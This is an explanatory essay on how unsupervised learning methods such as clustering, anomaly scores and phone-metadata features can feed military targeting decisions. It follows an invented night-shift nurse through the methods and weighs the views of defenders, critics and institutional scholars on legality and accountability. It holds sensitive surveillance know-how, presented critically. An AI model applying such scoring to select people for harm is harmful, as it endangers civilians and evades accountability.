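# Unsupervised learning in targeting decisions: sorting people by behaviour, and who answers for the result

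## How algorithms group people, and how a person becomes a target

Unsupervised learning uses computers to find groups, patterns or oddities in data that nobody has labelled. Shops use it to sort customers, and banks use it to spot strange payments. Intelligence agencies and armed forces hold comparable records about people in conflict zones, such as whom they call, where they sleep and how far they travel. Software that sorts people by those records can help officials decide whom to watch, detain or attack. Decisions to attack are part of targeting, which Vestner (2024) defines in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation through the Use of Artificial Intelligence* as selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each.

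Whether anyone can answer for a mistake depends a good deal on what the software did. The basic methods are simple enough to work through by hand.

### From phone records to a row of numbers

Amina, an invented example, is a nurse who works nights in a city hospital. Each time she calls or texts, her network operator stores a record. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), a study set in rural Togo, lists the typical contents of such a record: the numbers of the caller and recipient, the time, the length of the call and the location of the cell tower that carried it. This is usually called metadata because it leaves out the content of the call. An agency that collects it may know Amina only as a phone number or SIM card, which intelligence analysts call a selector.

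In a month Amina leaves 100 records and her neighbour leaves 300. Standard methods cannot compare two lists of different lengths, so an analyst first reduces each list to a short row of numbers called features. Each feature measures one thing about a person, and every person's row has the same features. The features below resemble those that *Mobile phone indicators and their relation to the socioeconomic organisation of cities* (2018) drew from French call records, but the values are invented.

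| Feature | Amina | Average user | Typical spread | Amina, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and texts in the month | 100 | 140 | 80 | −0.5 |
| Share between 7pm and 9am | 70% | 35% | 20 points | +1.75 |
| Different contacts | 26 | 30 | 20 | −0.2 |
| Radius of gyration | 4.9 km | 7 km | 7 km | −0.3 |

The radius of gyration measures how widely a person moves. *Awakening City* (2022), a study of daily rhythms in phone data, describes it as the radius of the circle in which a person, represented by a SIM card, can usually be found:

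$$r_g = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i (r_i - r_{cm})^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the position of a place, $n_i$ the number of visits to it, $N$ the total number of visits and $r_{cm}$ the average position over all visits. If 60 of Amina's records come from the tower near her home and 40 from the hospital's tower 10 km away, her average position is 4 km from home, and the formula gives $\sqrt{0.6 \times 4^2 + 0.4 \times 6^2}$, or about 4.9 km.

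The last column of the table shows every feature on a common scale, calculated by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Without that step, a feature that runs into the hundreds would outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1.

Somebody has to choose which features to use, and there are many. The *bandicoot* software toolbox (de Montjoye, Rocher and Pentland, 2016) can extract more than 1,442 from ordinary phone metadata. These features overlap heavily. *Exploring the Mobility of Mobile Phone Users* (2012) used 50 features and found a correlation of about 0.9 between the number of calls and the number of callers. If a measure of distance between people includes both, it counts calling activity nearly twice, without anyone having decided to give it that weight.

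### Labels, no labels, a few labels

Supervised learning needs examples that people have already labelled. In a civilian case, the cash-transfer programme *Novissi* in Togo used phone records, almost the same data as in Amina's row, to find poor households. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) describes how about 4,200 subscribers answered a survey on their daily consumption, and the researchers matched each answer to ten features of that person's phone use. They then fitted a ridge regression, a weighted sum of the features with the weights held small, so that the sum came close to the surveyed figure. A computer can then use the weights to estimate consumption for people who never saw the survey. The survey answers are the labels, and holding some back from the fitting makes it possible to check how far off the estimates are.

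Unsupervised learning uses only the rows of data. An algorithm might group Amina with bakers, taxi drivers and security guards because they all use their phones at night. It doesn't name the group, so a person has to look at the members afterwards and decide what, if anything, they have in common.

Agencies hunting for members of an armed group are often between these two. They have confirmed a few members and know nothing about a vast number of other people. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning, and Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain its central difficulty with a medical example. A patient's file lists the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but rarely the ones the patient does not have, so a file that doesn't mention diabetes may belong to someone without the disease or to a diabetic who never went to the doctor.

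The way round this is an assumption about how the known cases came to be known. If they are a random draw from all true members, then for a person with features $x$

$$\Pr(\text{known member} \mid x) = c \times \Pr(\text{member} \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the share of all members whom the agency already knows. Suppose it knows one member in fifty. Someone with a 50% chance of being a member then gets a value of 0.01, and someone with a 10% chance gets 0.002. Both values are far too low, but the order is right, and a ranking may be all the agency wants. The assumption carries the whole weight, however. If the agency caught its known members because they were careless with their phones, the algorithm learns what careless members look like, and may rank a careless civilian above a careful fighter. Bekker and Davis note that many applications suffer from bias of this sort, and that correcting for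 it requires knowing how the selection worked or making further assumptions. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency project that scored phone users in Pakistan, belongs to this family.

### Finding groups

The best-known way to find groups is k-means. The version in general use is Lloyd's algorithm, which *Breathing K-Means* (2020) sets out in four steps:

1. Choose $k$ starting centres.
2. Assign each person to the nearest centre.
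3. Move each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

For example, suppose the algorithm groups six people by one feature, the share of their phone use that happens at night: 5, 10, 15, 60, 70 and 85 per cent. Amina is at 70. $k$ is 2, and the centres start at 5 and 10. In the first round, only the person at 5 joins the first centre. Everyone else joins the second, which moves to their average, 48. In the second round, the people at 10 and 15 are closer to 5 than to 48, so they switch. Despite the poor starting centres, the groups are now {5, 10, 15} and {60, 70, 85}, and further rounds don't change them.

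With $k$ set to 3 and centres starting at 5, 10 and 70, the procedure stops at {5}, {10, 15} and {60, 70, 85}. With centres starting at 10, 60 and 85, it stops at {5, 10, 15}, {60, 70} and {85}. Amina shares a group with the heaviest night user in one run and not in the other, although nothing about either of them has changed. The second result is mathematically better, because k-means is meant to minimise the sum of squared distances from people to their centres, which is 100 in the second run and about 329 in the first. But Lloyd's algorithm only improves on its starting centres, and it can stop before it reaches the best grouping. *Breathing K-Means* warns that the quality of its solutions can vary enormously with the starting centres. Practitioners normally run it many times and keep the best result, but this does not settle whether $k$ should have been 2 or 3.

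The trouble can be worse with many noisy features. In *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) proved that under some conditions Lloyd's algorithm returns the groups it started with. This happens because each person's own numbers count towards their group's average and so pull its centre towards them. If two groups of ten are correct except that Amina is in the wrong one, the paper's formulas show that she will on average be nearer to the wrong centre once the random noise in each feature has a variance more than about eight times that of the true group centres. Adding features of the same quality then makes the wrong result close to certain. A variant that the statistician John Hartigan published in 1975 moves one person at a time and corrects for this pull. Lederman and colleagues proved that it finds the true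 groups where Lloyd's version is stuck, so the data did contain enough information to find them.

It is less clear how far this result applies to intelligence work. The proof requires the number of features to grow roughly as the cube of the number of people. That condition fits a dozen suspects with thousands of measurements each, but not millions of subscribers with 1,442 features each.

Other methods define a group differently. *Data clustering* (2024), a review of the field, distinguishes algorithms that minimise distances from those that look for dense regions or for hierarchies. Hierarchical clustering, in its common form, starts with each person in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left, which produces a tree. It uses no starting centres, so the same data give the same tree, apart from ties. If the distance between two groups is the gap between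 their nearest members, the six night users merge at distances of 5, 5, 10, 15 and 45. The analyst still decides where to cut the tree, and a cut at 20 gives two groups while a cut at 12 gives three.

### Finding oddities

An anomaly is a person or event far from what is normal in the data, so the result depends on whose behaviour defines normal. Some detectors compare each person with everybody else. An isolation forest, for instance, repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one person from the rest. Unusual people can be separated in few splits. Any such method puts Amina at risk. *BeSTAD* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a case close to hers as an example of a mistaken flag, in which a night-shift health worker commutes at midnight while most of the population is asleep.

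Their remedy is to compare people with their own past. Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi (2026), in *IBAD*, do the same one day at a time. They borrow a technique from text analysis that finds recurring topics in documents, and treat each day as a document and each time slot's activity as a word. Run on a US travel survey, with the number of patterns fixed in advance at six, the technique produced recognisable daily templates, among them a nine-to-five worker's day, a student's day and a day at home. A neural network then predicts, from a person's history, what mixture of templates the next day should show. The anomaly score measures how far the actual day departs from the prediction:

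$$\text{score} = \sum_k \text{actual}_k \times \ln\frac{\text{actual}_k}{\text{predicted}_k}$$

If the network predicts a day of 60% work, 30% leisure and 10% home, an actual day of 70% work, 25% leisure and 5% home scores about 0.03, while one of 5% work, 15% leisure and 80% home scores about 1.44.

Amina's night work no longer counts against her under this method, because it is her routine, but starting a new job or caring for a sick parent across town would. Methods of this kind detect change, and tests so far have shown little about whether the change matters. Azarijoo and colleagues had no records of real behavioural anomalies for their two test sets, so they created artificial ones by replacing a day in a person's records with a day from another time in the same records or from someone else's.

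### From a distance to a list

Any of these methods can yield a score, a number that ranks people. The simplest score is a distance. Squaring Amina's four rescaled features, adding them up and taking the square root gives her distance from the average user, about 1.9 units. An analyst with data on a few known fighters could measure her distance from them instead. Xie and colleagues take six measures of how a person's travel has changed, such as new kinds of trip or a different order of trips, weight them by hand from 0.25 to 0.10, and add them up.

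A threshold turns the ranking into a list. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, worked with the AI Now Institute to produce *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an attack. In it, software rates residents from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the opposing army and classifies everyone rated seven or above as a member. The Israeli system Lavender reportedly rated residents of Gaza in a similar way. Lowering the cut-off reduces the miss rate, the share of true members who are not flagged, but raises the false alarm rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged. A cut-off by rank flags a fixed share of people, however many of them are fighters. For example, a cut-off at the top 0.1% of five million subscribers flags 5,000 people even if the country has no fighters.

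A method can also rank people fairly well overall and still put mostly the wrong people at the top of its list. Xie and colleagues tested their anomaly score on 6,000 simulated residents of Los Angeles. It ranked a randomly chosen anomalous person above a randomly chosen normal one about 78% of the time. Yet its average precision, which reflects how many of the people near the top really belong there, was 0.0096 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They attribute the low figure partly to the method flagging genuine changes of routine that the benchmark does not count as anomalies. That may well be right, but the people whose routines had changed would still be on the list.

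### From a list to an attack

Several steps separate a list of names or phone numbers from an attack. US and NATO doctrine divide deliberate targeting into six phases, which Vestner summarises: set the commander's objectives, develop and validate targets, weigh the available means, decide and assign forces, plan and carry out the attack, and assess the result. For targets that appear at short notice, the US manual *JP 3-60* (2018) has a faster sequence of find, fix, track, target and engage. The software around these steps consists mostly of decision support systems, which recommend or rank options while a person formally decides. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports that some machine-learning systems can predict a person's suspected links with a terrorist organisation, or their rank within it, from their contacts with others in the network.

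The table follows the process in plainer terms and marks the points at which a grouping or a score could come in.

| Stage | What staff do | Possible entry of a grouping or score |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Intercept and store calls, locations and images | Flags direct sensors towards certain phones or places |
| Identification | Work out who a person is and what role they play | Clusters of similar users; a score for membership or seniority |
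| Selection | Validate candidates, check legality, set priorities | The score fixes the order of review or goes into the file as evidence |
| Attack | Locate the person, confirm, choose a weapon, strike | An alert that a phone has reached a place or left its routine |
| Assessment | Establish what the attack did and whom it hit | Conclusions about the dead return as labels for the next model |

The same score of seven is used differently in different rows. Early on, it is a reason to look harder at Amina. If it is wrong, she loses her privacy and the analysts lose some hours. In the selection row, it can support a nomination for attack, and a mistake can kill her. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, separates these two uses by keeping separate lists. The candidate target list holds entities that nobody has yet validated. An entry must be validated before it can move to the joint or restricted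 target list and be considered for the target nomination list.

The separation between the lists holds only if analysts learn something new about a person before moving them from one to the next. Suppose the score picked Amina out for her night calls, and the surveillance that follows reports that she makes calls at night. The report adds to her file but provides no new evidence. Haste has a similar effect. The analyst in Airwars' story has three minutes to review the grounds for a rating, and skips some of them. In a signature strike, an attack on people chosen because their behaviour fits a pattern, the attacker may not know who those people are.

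### Where an unsupervised step can sit

No publicly documented system picks people for attack by unsupervised learning alone. The best-documented cases combine unsupervised steps with a few labelled examples, and outsiders can seldom see everything that was combined. Nadibaidze and colleagues say it is often hard to pinpoint which technologies the systems in their review use. Research prototypes are more open, and they show several places where an unsupervised step can go unnoticed.

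Unsupervised learning can produce the features that a classifier uses. BeSTAD goes beyond quantities like the number of night calls by using a neural network to compress each trip into a set of numbers that have no everyday names. Its later steps work on those numbers. An agency could feed such numbers to a classifier trained on known fighters and accurately describe the product as supervised.

Clustering can also influence targeting during exploration. For example, an analyst might run k-means on data from a city's phones, notice three known couriers in group four and start calling it the courier group. If that name is later used as a training label, a guess about the group is treated as a fact about everyone in it. *IBAD* includes a harmless version of this step. Its first stage finds template mixtures without labels, and its second stage learns to predict those mixtures as "ground truth".

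Another approach is to learn what normal life looks like. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has a programme called HAYSTAC to do this. *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023), the launch notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes systems that model how populations move and give alerts when worrying anomalies appear. IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025), a programme leaflet, sets the goal of identifying 80% of anomalous activity. IARPA also funded BeSTAD, and two of its five authors work at Novateur, one of HAYSTAC's two main contractors. All of this is research, and neither HAYSTAC document describes a use in targeting. Encryption helps explain the demand for such methods. Voutaz (2025), in *Machine Learning for Intelligence*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement office, points out that encryption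 now hides the content of most communications. Analysts can still see who contacts whom and look for sudden changes in that network.

Labels can also enter methods that are called unsupervised. Xie and colleagues trained BeSTAD only on trips from a period they assumed was normal, and tuned its weights for performance on the same simulated benchmark that supplied the test answers. The word "unsupervised" is therefore weak evidence of how much human judgement went into a system, and of what kind.

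### The rules an attack has to meet

None of these scores has a legal meaning of its own. Under NATO's doctrine, calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and a legal assessment has to come first.

That assessment starts with distinction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that only "combatants, fighters, civilians directly participating in hostilities and military objectives" may be directly attacked. Other civilians are protected, and according to the ICRC, those who take a direct part lose their protection only while they do so. Its guidance, which remains controversial, defines direct participation as an act that reaches a certain threshold of harm, causes that harm directly and is linked to the conflict by supporting one side against another. Vestner considers this link the hardest to establish because it depends heavily on the person's apparent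 intent. A call record can show that Amina rang a fighter's number, but not whether they discussed an ambush or how to dress a wound.

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilians. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept the principle of distinction itself as binding.

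The treaty sets no percentage for how much doubt is too much. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the law does not set one fixed level of certainty for every attack, and that such a level would neither match practice nor capture the balance the law has to strike. A program with a cut-off at seven applies a fixed level of this kind. Vestner expects software to push the law away from the judgement of a reasonable commander and towards levels of statistical certainty set beforehand.

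If the attack goes ahead and Amina was only a nurse, somebody ought to answer for it. An accountability gap exists when a decision harms someone and nobody is able or required to explain it, justify it and bear the consequences. Explaining the decision means saying, in terms another person can check, how she came to be on the list. Justifying it means showing that its grounds satisfied the law and the force's own rules at the time. A person or an institution may bear the consequences, which could be prosecution, dismissal or paying compensation to her family. Any one of these three can be missing even when the others are present. For example, an army might pay her family without finding out why she scored a seven, or publish all the code and still have no lawful reason for the strike.

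## Three views on choosing targets from patterns of behaviour

Everyone in the debate about these methods agrees that a nurse should not die because of the hours she keeps, but they disagree about how to prevent it. Defenders of behavioural targeting want good software with a person in charge of it. Critics who object in principle think it is a mistake to look for enemies this way at all, and that better software would only repeat the mistake faster. Others blame the permissive rules, secrecy and thin investigations around the software, most of which are older than machine learning. These camps overlap, and Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has given good arguments to both the defenders and the people who blame institutions.

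### Enemies known by what they do

The defence starts from American forces' duty under international law to establish people's affiliations and intentions. Deeks observes in *Predicting Enemies* (2018) that in wars between states, enemy forces are easy to identify and their roles are fairly predictable. Al Qaeda and Islamic State were harder for the United States because their fighters lived among civilians and looked like them. On this argument, a record of what someone does is the main evidence an army has for telling fighters from civilians. Without it, soldiers have only cruder signs, such as a man's age or the village he lives in.

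American intelligence officials built a doctrine on this idea from about 2010 and called it activity-based intelligence. Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), quotes its advocates at length before attacking them. Edwin Tse, a technologist at the arms company Northrop Grumman, argued that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, compared intelligence work to searching an ocean for an object that may or may not be a fish. The analyst does not know at the start whether the object exists and, if it does, has to find it, identify it and work out how it relates to everything else in the water.

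Long's ocean fairly describes the problem that unsupervised learning addresses. A classifier trained on known fighters can find more people like them, but it helps little when a group changes its habits or a new group appears. Clustering and anomaly detection do not have that limit, which makes them attractive to an agency worried about enemies it has not yet encountered.

The next problem is volume, which Yossi Sariel has described bluntly. Sariel commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, from February 2021 to September 2024, according to his Wikipedia biography, *Yossi Sariel*. He set out his argument in *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) reprints a paragraph in which +972 Magazine says it confirmed that the unit's commander was the author.

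Sariel's main example is the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. It fired more than 4,000 rockets into Israel over 33 days in 2006, and by the time he wrote it had more than 100,000. It keeps them in towns and villages, so Israel struggles to find the launchers and struggles even more to hit them without killing residents. Sariel imagines an army with 80,000 targets ready before a war and 1,500 new ones each day of the fighting. Thousands of investigators would need years to prepare the first list by hand, he writes, and a few weeks or months later nobody could say which entries were still relevant. Hiring more investigators would not produce enough new targets once the war began. He calls this a "human bottleneck", because people have to find and approve each target.

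His daily figure is about one new target a minute, round the clock. At twenty minutes per target, checking a single day's list would take 500 hours, or eight-hour shifts for more than sixty officers. Sariel proposes a "targets machine" that draws on all the data and sensors in the field. Armies appear to find such claims persuasive. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* says the Israeli military apparently judged its Lavender system more accurate than people at finding suspected Hamas members, and much faster.

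Sariel presents speed as a way to protect civilians too. He wants "targets in context", meaning that the software should also report whether a launcher has a crew at that moment and whether an attack could avoid civilians. Because people move, an old list cannot provide this information. With a current report, the army could wait until the street is empty.

This example concerns launchers, and a rocket launcher is a military objective whoever is standing beside it. Sariel comes closer to sorting people in his preface, which is about Robert Bowers, who murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. Bowers was on no watch list. Sariel imagines a warning light that comes on when an unfamiliar phone enters the grounds, then a camera that recognises Bowers's face, then alerts based on his gun licence and his posts about Jews and migrants. The first step is anomaly detection and needs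 no labels. Face recognition, as Sariel explains, depends on training with many labelled pictures. The last step requires judging what the posts and the licence mean together, and Sariel wants people involved in that. He says machine learning alone could neither predict the threat Bowers posed nor decide to investigate him.

### One standard, fewer deaths, and some conditions

Defenders say that human analysts are inconsistent as well as slow. Two analysts can disagree about the same file, and one analyst can judge it differently when tired. Deeks takes her evidence on this from American courts, where judges use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. One study she cites estimated that a bail algorithm would reduce crime by about 20% without increasing the number of people detained, by recommending that judges detain different people. Other writers she cites consider such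 scores less biased than judges.

She then applies the argument to war. The United States detained at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq, and international law requires states to review periodically whether to keep holding some kinds of detainee. Deeks thinks a carefully designed score could help reviewers avoid their own biases, keep to the legal standard and consider more of the evidence already in government files. She adds that reliable targeting algorithms might also make operations more precise.

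Bail scores are supervised, with labels from court records of who failed to return, so the bail studies don't show how well a clustering program would do. But a clustering program shares one advantage with bail scores, which is that it measures everybody by the same features and the same distance. An agency can write that measure down, rerun it on the same data and check whether it treats similar people alike, which it can't do with an analyst's hunch.

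Some defenders go further and want to use the technology mainly to keep civilians alive. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, argue that debate about military AI has concentrated on the ban on attacking civilians and neglected the duty to take all feasible precautions to protect them. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, a US research organisation that has analysed several thousand real incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. They use that record to find the points at which an alert might have prevented the harm, and suggest starting with four:

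- People have walked into the area around a target while the crew is concentrating on the target itself.
- Something has changed since planners estimated the likely harm to civilians, such as the number of vehicles beside a building.
- The crew has confused two vehicles and is now following a civilian's car in place of a suspect's.
- The crew has missed a protected symbol, such as a red cross.

Recognising a red cross is normally a supervised task, but a program can find differences between two photographs of a street without any labels. Lewis and Ilachinski also list better knowledge of civilians' pattern of life, the routine that long observation reveals. Here Amina's odd hours would work in her favour, because a planner who knew them could delay a strike until she had left for the hospital. Lewis and Ilachinski re-examined a drone strike in Kabul that killed civilians and found that several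 of their proposed tools addressed its causes. They treat this as a first check on the idea and say no tool will remove the risk altogether.

Defenders attach conditions, most importantly that the output only informs a person's decision. Deeks limits her argument to what she calls modest algorithms, which recommend targets and deployments but leave the decision to military officials. She also wants the armed forces to disclose how, when, why and on what legal basis they use them. She warns that turning legal limits into computer code will be hard. As an example of what can go wrong, she says policing software could give a pastor a "red" threat rating because he befriends young men with arrest records and spends so much time with them.

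Sariel's condition is looser. He says a machine cannot understand context and has neither feelings nor ethics, so he wants human and machine to reach "mutual decisions". His model is the *havruta*, a pair of people who study Jewish texts together, and he illustrates it with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Yohanan had a study partner who met each of his ideas with 24 reasons why it was wrong. When the partner died, a clever student took his place and offered 24 reasons why the rabbi was right, and the rabbi despaired because he no longer learned anything. By this standard, an officer or a program that always agreed with the other would be useless. But when a decision is mutual, it is harder to say whose it was than when an official is free to reject a recommendation.

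### The submarine and the terrorist

Critics who object in principle say that none of these conditions addresses the real problem. In *Oceanic enemy*, the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou (2015) looks for the problem's origin in submarine detection. He recounts that the US Navy set up a network of underwater microphones in the 1950s. Cables carried the sounds to stations on the coast, where machines drew them as lines on paper. Technicians learned to tell a submarine from a school of fish by the shape and shade of the lines, and they called a pattern that matched a known kind of vessel a "signature". On 6 July 1962 a serviceman in Barbados spotted the signature of a Soviet nuclear submarine there for the first time.

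Forty years later John Poindexter, an admiral who had begun his career in a unit that tracked Soviet submarines, was running a programme called Total Information Awareness for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. When he introduced it at a conference in August 2002, he said the navy had looked for submarines in an ocean of noise, and now "we must find the terrorists in a world of noise". He said terrorists would leave signatures in phone records, bank details and official files. A "red team" would invent possible attacks and list the preparations each would need, and computers would search the records for people making those preparations.

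Chamayou illustrates the method with two men called Bill and Ted, who live at the same address, rent a truck, visit a sensitive site and buy ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used in a bomb. A sceptical expert pointed out at a congressional hearing that most of the farmers in Nebraska might fit the same description. Chamayou thinks the problem goes beyond a badly drawn pattern, because a political intention leaves no constant trace, unlike a submarine's engine, which necessarily makes a noise and makes the same one every day. Official definitions identify terrorism by its purpose, roughly that of frightening people for political ends, and people can pursue that purpose in countless ways that have no purchase, journey or phone call in common. If so, collecting more data will not reveal a signature, because none exists.

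People also adapt to avoid detection. Researchers who worked on these methods admitted that a terrorist could stop contacting other terrorists or create misleading records. Chamayou concludes that any well-informed group can escape, and so the system can work only against people who keep their activities private but are not seriously hiding. Congress withdrew the programme's funding in 2003, though he says the work continued secretly elsewhere.

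Chamayou's argument is strongest against a search for terrorism in general. A particular armed group may have couriers, safe houses and a routine for moving between them, and those habits could produce a shared pattern for a time. In Poindexter's method, people were to write the patterns by hand, so it was not unsupervised. But if Chamayou is right that no shared pattern exists, training a classifier on past terrorists also fails, and an agency that still wants to use its data has a motive to look for anything unusual instead.

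### From enemies to anomalies and clusters

Aradau and Blanke (2017) argue in *Governing others* that this change of method creates a new kind of suspect. They compared the computing literature on finding outliers with leaked and declassified intelligence documents and the British government's published case for bulk surveillance. States have long described the people they fear as enemies, who oppose them in a conflict, or as abnormal, because they depart from some norm of law, health or conduct. Aradau and Blanke argue that anomaly detection produces an "other" who may be neither.

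They find that anomalies appear in three forms, as dots, spikes and nodes. Amina could be all three. On a chart of all phone users, her night calls make her a dot far from the crowd. On the evening of a bus crash, she makes many more calls than usual and becomes a spike. In a diagram of who calls whom, she is a node connecting dozens of otherwise unconnected families who each have a relative in her ward.

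The difference matters in practice when she tries to contest the description. If officials called her an enemy, she could answer that she had never helped one, and if they accused her of breaking a law, she could point to what the law says. She cannot deny being an anomaly, because her hours really are unusual, and nobody has accused her of anything she could disprove. Aradau and Blanke conclude that the vocabulary scholars use to criticise security policy, much of it about how states construct enemies, no longer fits what agencies do.

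Clustering people into groups raises a similar difficulty. In *Machine learning political orders*, Amoore (2022) distinguishes the group a program finds from what she calls its attributes, the qualities people then ascribe to it, such as being dangerous or easily swayed by a certain kind of advertisement. She argues that these attributes come from politics and not from the data. In the earlier example, the analyst gave the name "courier group" to the phone users the program had put in group four.

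Amoore thinks the trouble starts before analysts name the clusters, so more careful naming would not fix it. She argues that clusters take the place of groups that can speak. Members of a party, a union or a nation usually know that they belong to it, and they can argue about what it stands for, make demands in its name or leave. She concedes that whoever describes a group partly creates it. But a crowd in a square can always mean more than anyone says about it, whereas an algorithm reduces its cluster to a single output that officials can act on. The members of group four have never met and do not know that the group exists, so nobody will complain on its behalf.

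Laws against discrimination also have trouble with such groups. In 2020 campaigners challenged an algorithm that the British Home Office used to sort visa applications into high, medium and low risk, because nationality was among its inputs. The Home Office agreed to remove nationality. Amoore says this would arguably have changed the results a good deal if people had written all the rules by hand. But a program that learns its own features could recreate much the same division from applicants' travel, family ties and time spent abroad, and that division would not match any characteristic named in the law.

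She also objects that designers often start with the output they want, such as a cap on immigration, and adjust the model until it delivers that output. People then argue about the settings instead of the cap. Sariel's 1,500 targets a day could easily become a preset output like the cap. A team that has to deliver that number can always lower a threshold, without anyone having to ask whether there are 1,500 lawful targets to find each day.

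Amoore's most vivid case is that of Amara Majeed, an American student. In April 2019 Sri Lankan authorities published her photograph among those of people they wanted for the Easter Sunday bombings. According to *The deep border* (Amoore, 2021), a facial recognition system had matched her to somebody else, and she received death threats even though the police issued a correction the same day. Most commentators treated this as a technical error. Amoore asks what would happen if a learning system took in everything Majeed had written, including an open letter against anti-Muslim hatred in which she described her mission and how she meant to use her life. Out of context, "Muslim", "activist", "my mission" and "use my life" make an alarming cluster. The face match was an ordinary error by a supervised kind of system, and the reading of the letter is Amoore's illustration of what learning systems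 make possible. The case is therefore better evidence of how one threshold can upset a life than of clustering in use.

### Accurate about what?

Lucy Suchman, who studies the relations between people and machines at Lancaster University, focuses on the word "accuracy". In military use, it can mean that a missile hits the point it was aimed at, or that the person at that point was a lawful target. Suchman argues that officials use success in the first sense to claim success in the second. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in 2012 that arguably no earlier weapon had let the United States distinguish so effectively between al-Qaeda terrorists and innocent civilians. But someone makes that distinction, rightly or wrongly, before the launch, and the missile's guidance system plays no part in it.

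She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's record of US strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015 to show how much the confusion can hide.

| How the record classes the dead | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Civilians | 534 | 16.0% |
| High-profile or high-value targets | 52 | 1.6% |
| Other | 2,565 | 76.7% |
| Total | 3,341 | 100% |

Many of the people classed as "other" may have been ordinary fighters. But if three quarters of the dead fall into an uninformative category, nobody can say how accurate the campaign was in the legally relevant sense. Suchman has support from the defence on this point, since Lewis and Ilachinski note that a precision-guided weapon does not protect civilians whom an army has mistaken for a military target.

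A better record could answer this complaint about missing information, but Suchman also makes a deeper claim, that there may be no fact for the record to capture. She borrows from the philosopher and physicist Karen Barad the idea that an apparatus helps to make the things it measures, because it draws the boundaries between them. In her view, the category "militant" is made this way. Somebody decides that carrying a rifle, sharing a house or riding in a certain kind of pickup truck counts, and anyone who fits the description becomes a militant for the purposes of the attack.

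Suchman's main example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. People prepared its first training data for supervised learning by sorting 150,000 images into 38 categories. Suchman asks what those categories were and how anyone recognised an "ISIS pickup truck". Her questions would still apply to unsupervised learning, because people would still decide what counts when they chose the features and the measure of distance, and later when they named the clusters. Outsiders would find these decisions harder to see than the labels.

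Chamayou makes an empirical claim, that terrorists share no stable pattern, and a system that reliably found them would refute it. Amoore and Suchman could accept that such a system worked and still ask who had decided what it should look for. Because their objection doesn't depend on whether the system works, it is harder to refute, but also harder to turn into advice for an army choosing between two imperfect ways of finding a rocket crew.

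### Older than the software

The core of the institutional view is that deleting all of an army's targeting software would not make Amina's family any more likely to learn why she died if the army still kept poor records, classified its reports and declined to investigate. The view has no single main proponent, and the evidence for it is scattered through the work of people who disagree about most other things, including some of the critics in principle.

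Jon Lindsay, who served with a US special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province and later wrote an ethnography of it, found that its targeting process reinforced the unit's narrow picture of the war. According to Suchman's summary of his account, the unit had a mandate to produce targets and a preference for raids, and it met the mandate at the expense of engaging with influential local people. This did not require a learning algorithm, because an organisation that measures itself by how many targets it produces will find targets.

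Chamayou reports that General Stanley McChrystal's command in Iraq went from 18 raids a month in August 2004 to 300 a month in 2006. Analysts traced numbers from phones captured in one raid, and this led to further raids, sometimes on the same night and against people nobody had heard of that morning. According to the journalist Gareth Porter, anyone who visited a watched location or was in touch with a phone associated with it could count as part of the insurgent network. Chamayou objects that commanders came to base life-and-death decisions on such tracing tools, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had always meant for investigation, not as evidence.

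In contact chaining, the technique behind this, an analyst starts from one phone number, collects every number in contact with it, and repeats the step. This involves no machine learning. The outcome depends almost entirely on how many steps the rules allow. Chamayou quotes an official US report on a separate NSA programme, which collected Americans' phone records and allowed three steps. If each phone has 75 new contacts, the second step adds 75 × 75, or 5,625, numbers, and the third adds more than 420,000. Whoever chose to allow the third step made the collection about 75 times as large.

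Rules on the use of force can change the risk to civilians just as sharply. In March 2017 the US government declared parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of "active hostilities", which exempted them from rules that the Obama administration had introduced to prevent civilian casualties. Suchman reports that US counterterrorism strikes doubled after President Trump took office that January, and that secrecy about them increased. She cites this as a reason not to automate such a system further. It supports the institutional view at least as well, because a change of policy could alter the danger to someone like Amina without any change to the software.

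The legal duty to verify a target still applies when a commander uses a computer. An officer who attacks based on a score, like one who relies on an informer, must first do what is feasible to find out whether the source is right. Some philosophers answer that when a machine learns for itself, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. Holders of the institutional view reply that people chose the machine, the threshold and the time allowed for checking.

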